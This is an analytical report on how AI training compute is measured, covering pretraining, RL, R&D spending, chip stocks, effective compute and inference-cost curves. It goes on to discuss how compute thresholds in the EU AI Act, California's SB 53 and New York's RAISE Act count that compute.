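The best-known case for a return of pretraining scale is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document describing tests of the model, fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight earlier leading Claude models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. That put the model roughly five months ahead of schedule:

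5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years

Anthropic also calculated that its progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend bent at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it bent at Claude Opus 4.6. The higher factor depends on a gap of only two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model is enough to produce it.

A larger pretraining run would explain the jump. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. If better RL or faster research across the company had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 might have scored further above the line too, though Anthropic may not have had time to apply its newest methods to that model. Ryan Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had either enlarged or improved its pretraining. Anthropic credited its researchers'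 work but gave no details.

A moderate increase in compute could plausibly produce a jump of this size. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with about nine times the pretraining compute, taking the middle of Epoch AI's range for each. At that rate, a 5.8-point gain would take three to four times the compute. This estimate is very rough because the ranges are wide and GPT-4.5 also benefited from newer methods.

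Unofficial estimates put Mythos Preview's training compute near 10^27 FLOP. Sceptics reply that the long-term trend should have reached that level by then anyway, and the arithmetic supports them. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and growth of four to six times a year for 3.1 years would bring that to between 1.5 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate for Mythos Preview is slightly below that range.

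Both sides can be right, because the compute trend follows the largest runs, while the AECI trend follows Anthropic's best models. After GPT-4, the strongest models stopped growing for about two years while the largest runs kept growing. A company that had fallen below the compute trend would have to increase its pretraining compute unusually fast to catch up. Its models would perhaps make a one-time jump in capability, without any break in the industry's trend, and progress would then return to its earlier rate.

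The estimate of 10^27 FLOP remains unconfirmed. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement about most of its 2026 models only if Mythos Preview is an exception. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov thought that Opus 5.5 was probably another exception, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. The loss data neither confirm nor rule out the 10^27 estimate. Mythos Preview's loss was 0.250, down from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14 months earlier, but a bigger run, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed to that fall.

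### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed a similar jump, the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model, to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A statement from the developer is better evidence than outside guesses about Mythos. But Google DeepMind didn't say how much each cause contributed, and "compute" could mean pretraining, RL or the experiments that preceded the final run. The statement supports the view that more compute still improves capability, but it is weak evidence about pretraining in particular.

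### Falling loss, larger runs and value for money

A falling loss doesn't prove that companies are training on more compute, or that doing so is worthwhile. Those claims need their own evidence, but arguments about whether pretraining is "back" often treat a falling loss as proof of one or the other.

The best-supported claim is that loss still falls predictably as compute grows. GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from the Llama 3 models, and Kaplan describes loss as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models show no sign of a floor in loss. However, a real test of predictability needs losses plotted against FLOP, and neither company has published those for its leading models.

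A lower loss does not show that pretraining runs are still growing in FLOP, because better algorithms also reduce loss. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and Astra. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fall of that size takes about 30 times the compute. But if algorithms improved threefold each year for two and a half years, they would account for a factor of about 16, and the run itself would only need to double. Neither the scaling law nor the rate of algorithmic improvement comes from OpenAI's code or its current models, so this calculation illustrates the problem but does not estimate Astra's compute. Epoch AI's data show that the largest runs in the industry have kept growing, while Anthropic's disclosure shows that a model can lead without having one of the largest runs.

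Whether a larger pretraining run is worthwhile depends on what else the same chips could do. In 2025 OpenAI gained more from RL on smaller models than from GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run, but that advantage shrank as RL budgets grew. RL is also more productive when it starts from a better base model. Both considerations favour pretraining more in 2026 than they did in 2024, and OpenAI's renewed progress in lowering loss suggests that it has put more effort into pretraining.

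No leading developer has published both the cost of a larger pretraining run and the capability it added. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, but would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

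## What could be counted in place of pretraining FLOP?

No other quantity does everything that pretraining FLOP once did. Measures of a single model leave out much of the compute behind it, and measures that include that compute describe a whole company. Pretraining loss predicts strength better than FLOP does, but for closed models only the developer can measure it. The main alternatives are:

| Measure | What it counts | What outsiders can find out | How it misleads |
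|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Pretraining and post-training of one final model | Estimates for many models, some very rough | Treats all FLOP as equally useful |
| Post-training compute | Fine-tuning and RL of one model | Little about the leading models | Its value depends on the base model and the tasks |
| R&D compute | All compute a developer uses to make models | Spending at a few companies | Does not belong to any one model |
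| Stock of chips | All the computing capacity a developer uses | Estimates for five developers | Includes capacity that serves customers |
| Effective compute | Training compute, adjusted for better methods | Rough estimates of the adjustment | The adjustment is uncertain by orders of magnitude |
| Score against inference spending | What a model achieves at each budget | Direct tests of released models | Depends on how the tester sets up the test |

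### Total training compute

The smallest change is to count both pretraining and post-training compute for one final model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the method behind its database of models, also includes the pretraining of any base model that the final model builds on. The database lists compute that developers describe as fine-tuning in a separate column, so finding the total can require adding the two figures.

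Epoch AI rates its estimates by how far off they might be. There should be a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative, so the 90% range is about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that would explain the new model's scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, so Epoch AI labels them to let researchers leave them out. If the models used to fit the curve had little RL, gains from RL would also show up as extra pretraining in the estimate.

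The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* counting every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision. It would leave out discarded versions of a model and operations that a chip repeats only to save memory, because neither adds to what the final model can do. If a developer merges separately trained models and then trains the result as a whole, the Forum would count all of their compute. It would treat a chat model and a separate safety filter as two models if they were never trained together.

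Adding up FLOP in this way hides the fact that some FLOP improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1 at high reasoning effort. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, up from 50%. Reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the training compute, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, which is too little to see on most charts. Part of the gain came from longer answers, which use compute that no measure of training includes. Training compute also leaves out tools such as web search or a programming environment, although o3 scored much higher with them than without.

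Total training compute still has practical advantages. A developer decides roughly how much to use before training begins, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch AI and its co-authors therefore suggest using it to choose which models to examine more closely, without expecting it to predict exactly how capable they are.

### Compute that reaches a model through other models

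A model can benefit from compute used for other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, though DistilBERT could not have been made without it.

Synthetic data raises the same problem. A model with N_t active parameters uses about 2N_t FLOP to write a token, and a student with N_s parameters uses about 6N_s to train on it once. The ratio of writing to training is therefore

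2N_t / 6N_s = N_t / 3N_s

If the model that generates synthetic text is ten times the size of the model trained on it, generating the text takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it. The ratio falls if the smaller model is trained on the text several times, and rises if the developer discards much of the text. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its unusually large share of such data.

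RL also uses compute that a simple sum leaves out. Developers train separate reward models to grade attempts, and OpenAI researchers credited such models with part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several other ways a count can miss compute, including expanding a trained model into a larger one.

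When a company builds on another company's model, counting only its own training can leave out most of the compute. Counting Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra but not Meta's pretraining of the underlying Llama model would miss more than 99% of the two combined. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, leaving out Moonshot's pretraining would miss only 15% of the total.

### Post-training compute on its own

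A developer could report post-training compute separately, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. This would help explain why o3 is so much stronger than GPT-4o despite similar pretraining loss.

Outsiders have very little data on the leading models. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a stage that began at 1% of pretraining compute would overtake it in about 7 to 14 months, so the trend could not continue for long. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho wrote that there was too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable growth trend.

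Even an accurate figure for RL compute would be hard to interpret without knowing the base model, because in the chess experiments the same increase in RL compute improved better-pretrained models more. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, as with Phi-4-reasoning, also reduces the RL needed for a good score. The boundary between RL and pretraining compute is unclear too, since Cursor reports continued pretraining and RL as one figure.

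### R&D compute

R&D compute avoids most of these boundary problems by counting everything a developer uses to make models, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of this spending went into the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
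| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, who carried out the study, matched that spending with models released about three months later, since a company pays for the work before the release. They then converted the FLOP of each final run into dollars:

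cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing pretraining utilisation from a range of 15% to 35% and the price per chip-hour from $1.50 to $3.00. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour give 3.7 million chip-hours and a cost of $7.4 million. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours, which is what the formula gives at 35% utilisation.

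The error bars are wide. A large part of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train (90% interval). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the company's total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The treatment of RL is also uncertain, because the study's main text assumes 5% to 20% utilisation but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make the RL in each final run two to five times as expensive.

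These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the chip time at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, the final runs perform 18% of the FLOP.

Even so, we can be fairly confident that final runs made up less than half of spending at all three companies, because even MiniMax's share would have to more than double to become a majority. This also means that a rival who already knows which ideas work could reproduce a model with a fraction of the original R&D compute. Companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly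 fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

R&D compute can therefore overstate what it takes to copy a model and understate what a copier gains from other companies' work. Outsiders also rarely see the figures, and Z.ai's figure covers payments to outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

### One ledger under four counting rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company continues pretraining another firm's open model. It then uses RL to train four specialist models, which write training data for the final model, as DeepSeek's specialists did for V3.2. A larger model from a third company writes more training data. All amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

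| Use of compute | Pretraining only | Total training compute | Training plus inputs | The company's R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm's pretraining of the base | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Continued pretraining | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| RL on the final model | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RL on the four specialists | – | – | 12 | 12 |
| Writing synthetic data | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Training and running reward models | – | – | 2 | 2 |
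| Experiments and failed runs | – | – | – | 60 |
| **Total** | **35** | **41** | **60** | **90** |

The company itself used 5 units of compute for continued pretraining and 6 for RL on the final model. Together, these make up 12% of its R&D compute, close to the share Epoch AI estimated for Z.ai. The R&D total excludes the base model, even though the base model accounts for half of the 60 units that went into the final model and its inputs.

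The highest total is 2.6 times the lowest, which is less than the factor-of-three error that Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates. For a rough comparison between models, the choice among these four rules may therefore matter less than the quality of the data.

The ledger counts the compute used to write the synthetic data but not the compute used to train the larger model that wrote it. If that training took 200 units, including it would raise "training plus inputs" from 60 to 260. If ten companies bought data from the same model and each counted its training in full, their ledgers would together include 2,000 units for training that used 200. They could instead divide the 200 units in proportion to use. A company that bought 1% of everything the model ever wrote would then count 2 units, but only the seller knows that percentage.

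Double counting can also happen within one company. Each specialist took 3 units of RL on top of the 35 units of pretraining, so its total training compute is 38. Adding the totals of the four specialists and the final model gives

4 × 38 + 41 = 193

The actual total was 53 units of compute (35 for the shared pretraining, 12 for the specialists' RL and 6 for the final model's RL). A database that lists every released model separately will overstate the industry's total compute unless it counts shared pretraining only once.

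RL's low utilisation causes another error when the count starts from chip time. For a first assessment, the Frontier Model Forum accepts multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed, which assumes 100% utilisation. If the company achieved 30% utilisation in continued pretraining and 10% in RL, the 5 units of pretraining would appear as 17 and the 6 units of RL as 60, for a total of 77 instead of 11. RL's share would rise from 55% to 78%, so using the same method for both an RL-heavy model and an ordinary one would still give a wrong comparison.

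### A developer's whole stock of chips

The broadest measure of a company is all the computing capacity it uses, for research, training and customers together. Estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 appear in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which came out in September:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
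| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same advertised speed as an Nvidia H100 chip, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the estimates work and gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

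The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted power into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million chips for 2025, close to the first result. The two estimates for 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

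The other estimates need more guesswork. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic reportedly spending only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, unless most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year or its chips were much cheaper. The estimate for Google DeepMind is uncertain mainly because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

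The size of these fleets puts individual training runs in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D, or around 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 30% utilisation, this half of the fleet could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half days:

10^26 / (870,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 390,000 seconds

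No company could devote all its research chips to one run so neatly, but the calculation shows why the size of the largest run is a poor measure of how much a developer is investing.

Companies differ widely in how they divide compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, based on press reports of the company's projections. R&D took about 60% of the total at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had few paying users. Two developers with the same number of chips can therefore have very different amounts of compute available for research.

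A company's chip fleet may also grow because customer demand is rising, with no change in its models. Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips, and Epoch AI calculates that including or excluding these chips changes the estimates by 10% to 25%. The estimates measure capacity, not how much of the time the chips are busy.

Advertised speed is also a poor guide to how many answers a chip can produce, because inference depends heavily on memory. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting all the world's AI chips would be simpler but even less informative about frontier models. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these five developers together used less than half of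 the total at the end of 2025.

### Effective compute

All the measures so far treat a FLOP in 2026 as equal to a FLOP in 2020. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying a model's training compute by the compute-equivalent gain from better methods. For example, if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of a reference year, its effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

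The difficulty is estimating the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes capability to rise by an amount k each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and by a further amount Δb each year as methods improve. The yearly gain is then

e^(Δb / k)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from model families that one company trained at several sizes. Meta's first LLaMA models give a k of 0.18 and a Δb of 0.30, which implies a gain of about 5 times a year (95% interval 2 to 10). The LLaMA 2 models give about 4 times (1 to 10). Both results assume that better methods help small and large training runs by the same factor.

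Other approaches give very different results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and finds that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Ho collected published estimates for pretraining whose error bars ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess for all training was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

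Differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. Over three years, a gain of 2 times a year multiplies to 8, 10 times a year to 1,000, and 50 times a year to 125,000. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could therefore have an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 or 6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2023 terms, depending on which end of Ho's interval is right.

It may also be wrong to use a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of scale, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). The study compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. Ho reports that the gain was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, so it grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate it would reach roughly 14,000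 at 10^23 FLOP, and the study's fitted curves imply more than 20,000. Both figures are very long extrapolations, because none of the study's experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP.

If gains do depend on scale in this way, part of what looks like steady invention comes from using more compute with existing methods. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data account for most of the measured gain. A developer with a small budget would get much less from both changes than the headline figure suggests.

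Distillation can also inflate estimates of progress in methods. A student model that matches its teacher with 3% of the compute appears to show a 33-fold improvement in methods, but much of that apparent gain comes from the teacher's compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason. Ho suspects that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of the measured progress. He also notes that no published estimate fully captures post-training improvements, where reasoning models gained most.

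Effective compute helps explain why capability can rise while FLOP stays flat, but it is not an independent measure. Analysts infer the efficiency gain from model performance, so they can't then use it to show that compute caused that performance.

### Capability as a curve against inference spending

The remaining alternative is to measure what models can do and report the score at every level of inference spending. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, adopted a version of this after testing an early form of o3. The model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with a much larger budget. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize announced that reported results must include a measure of efficiency, initially cost.

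The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Lines connect each model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can see whether more reasoning still raises the score. The leaderboard omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, which keeps the comparison practical but leaves out what a larger budget could achieve.

METR notes that a single score at a fixed budget is enough when performance levels off early. When it keeps rising, the choice of budget can decide which model looks better, and METR points to criticism of such scores by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Suppose that two invented models improve in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of cost:

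| | Score at $1 per task | Score at $100 per task | Cost of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | $10,000 |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | $22 |

Model A scores higher than model B below about $6 per task and lower above it, so tests at $1 and $100 per task would rank them in opposite orders. One could instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score, but a model that levels off below that score has no such cost. Model A, for example, would reach 50% only if its trend continued for another factor of 100 in cost.

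A tester can reduce the curve to one number by deciding how much money a better score is worth, then finding the budget at which each model gives the most value. But the worth of a better score depends on the task. METR points out that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can matter far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

The curve also depends on the rules of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, AISI raised the budget from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million and let models submit answers repeatedly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that scores rose by 8.3 percentage points when the models were not told whether each answer was correct, and by 15.5 points when they were, though most real users cannot give that feedback.

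AISI's curves cannot fall, because a model keeps credit for its best answer even after replacing it with a worse one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct solutions, and scores did not change.

METR raises a further problem with drawing the whole curve from one long run. An agent may plan differently depending on its budget, just as a person plans differently with a week to finish a job than with a day. Its score after spending $10 of a $1,000 budget could be lower than its score in a run where it was told it had only $10. Separate runs at each budget avoid this but cost more.

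Anyone with access to the model and enough money can measure a curve, while the compute measures require the developer to disclose information about training. Measuring a curve can be expensive, though. AISI ran 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks ten times each with a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt, which allows up to 30 billion tokens for a single model. Prices also differ from compute because they include the provider's profit and can change while the model stays the same. And a curve can be measured only after the model exists, while a developer can plan training compute before the run begins.

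## What do laws with compute thresholds count?

Laws with compute thresholds count all the compute used to train a model, including pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. None of these laws counts the compute a released model uses to answer questions, so none reflects the gains from longer thinking.

| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it | Status |
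|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All work meant to raise the model's capabilities before release, including synthetic data | In effect for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run, later fine-tuning, RL and other material changes | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Definitions close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
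| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Pretraining and post-training, without synthetic data | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. By the estimates in earlier sections, GPT-4 is above the threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3 is below it at 3.3 × 10^24.

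The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe the count as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". They give pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL clearly fits the description too, although it is not listed.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. For a reasoning model, the estimate has to include RL that may not start for months. Pretraining of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but an RL run half that size would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

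The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the high-impact class.

In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 0.4% of the compute behind the Llama model it started from, while Cursor's later training for Composer 2.5 used about 570% of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute. RL can also decide closer cases. In the previous section's invented ledger, a company adds 5 units of continued pretraining to a 30-unit base model, or 17%. Its 6 units of RL on the final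 model raise the share to 37%, which makes the company a provider.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release. For example, a model released at 7 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 1.1 × 10^26 if its developer later added 4 × 10^25 of RL. The law does not list synthetic data generation among the compute that counts toward the total.

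According to the National Law Review, a developer is covered once it begins training a model above the compute threshold, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A smaller company that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report.

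The law sets no safety standards of its own and only requires developers to disclose what they do. That may change, because the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with an unusual rule for distilled models. A model distilled from a covered model was also covered if its own training compute cost more than $5 million, however few FLOP it used, so the rule directly addressed capability that a small model inherits from a large one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and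 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A fixed threshold can become too broad or too narrow over time. Orrick expects that as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^26 FLOP and the law will cover companies it was not written for. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that better algorithms may let developers build more dangerous models below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

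Anthropic revealed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, so some of the strongest models in the world fall below California's threshold. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, as it may have done with Mythos. But the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to models below the threshold.

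California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature. Its annual reports begin in 2027.

### How longer thinking gets around a threshold

In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were about to enact or revise AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Toby Ord examined how this shift affects compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He distinguished inference that serves users from inference that a developer uses to make training data, because the two weaken a threshold in different ways.

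Inference that serves users poses a problem because a regulator classifies a model once, by its training, while whoever runs the model decides how much inference it uses. Ord worried that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could, with enough inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla considers this unlikely because the gains from more inference level off, and because models with more training scored higher at every token budget in the data.

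With extra inference, a model trained just below a compute threshold can easily match one trained just above it, but a small model probably can't match a very large one. If it takes 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference to replace one of training, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need only about 2.3 times as much inference to match one trained with 10^26. Making up for a thousandfold gap in training compute would take about 4,000 times as much inference, which is probably beyond the range where inference can substitute for training.

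When inference produces training data, the gain becomes part of the model. A developer can repeatedly train new models on the best answers from long inference runs, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Ruiloba Portilla found this argument harder to dismiss because good answers are quickly becoming cheaper to produce.

For this second route, the EU's rule and California's could give very different totals. Suppose a model with N parameters writes answers, and the developer keeps one in 20 and trains a model of the same size on them once. Each token kept takes 20 × 2N = 40N FLOP to write and 6N to train on, so writing accounts for 87% of the total. The EU's method includes the compute used for writing, but a count that covered only training would leave it out.

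### Epoch AI's three objections

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team made a broader case against relying on thresholds, with three objections:

1. A single total treats all FLOP alike. The small amount of reasoning training behind o1 raised its scores far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have.
2. Developers use compute in ways that the rules miss. Besides distillation and reward models, they use models to filter training data and rate its quality, which even the EU's rule on synthetic data may not clearly cover.
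3. What a product can do depends on more than the model's training. For example, Claude Code gives a Claude model access to tools and outside data, which makes it a much better programmer without further training.

If only pretraining algorithms were improving, regulators could keep up by lowering the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that this is enough when the stages of training also keep changing, because no one understands well how much capability each use of compute adds or how the uses interact.

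The first objection has become weaker in one respect. It was strongest when RL brought very large gains but was only a few percent of total compute. Some developers now use at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The EU and California rules count both, so their totals reflect this shift better than pretraining FLOP alone would.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The usual defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI and its co-authors accept this because the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

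Some errors in a filter are acceptable if other rules correct them. In Europe, the Commission can correct them by designating models below 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which were below California's threshold although US government testing had found them far easier to turn against their users (hijack) or talk out of their safety rules (jailbreak) than similar American models. However, these security weaknesses don't show that the models could cause a catastrophe.

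Laws can also filter by revenue, and California already combines revenue with compute. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded company with few customers, as well as a secret government project. Still, adding one is a step towards regulating companies instead of models, which Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest as one alternative, along with more testing of capabilities and more research into better measures of compute.

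A compute threshold needs to be more accurate as a limit on training than as a filter for reporting. If a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, other safeguards may still catch it. But an agreement that forbids training above some amount of compute fails if a dangerous model can be trained with less.

### A separate limit for post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed limits of this second kind. Its technical governance team wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Ruiloba Portilla sets out its three thresholds:

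| Compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^22 FLOP of training | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
| More than 10^24 FLOP of training | Prohibited |

These are far below current practice. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

The separate limit on post-training matters most for models that already exist. Anyone can download a strong pretrained model and start RL on it. Without the post-training limit, they could use up to 10^24 FLOP before reaching the main limit. With it, they can use only 10^23.

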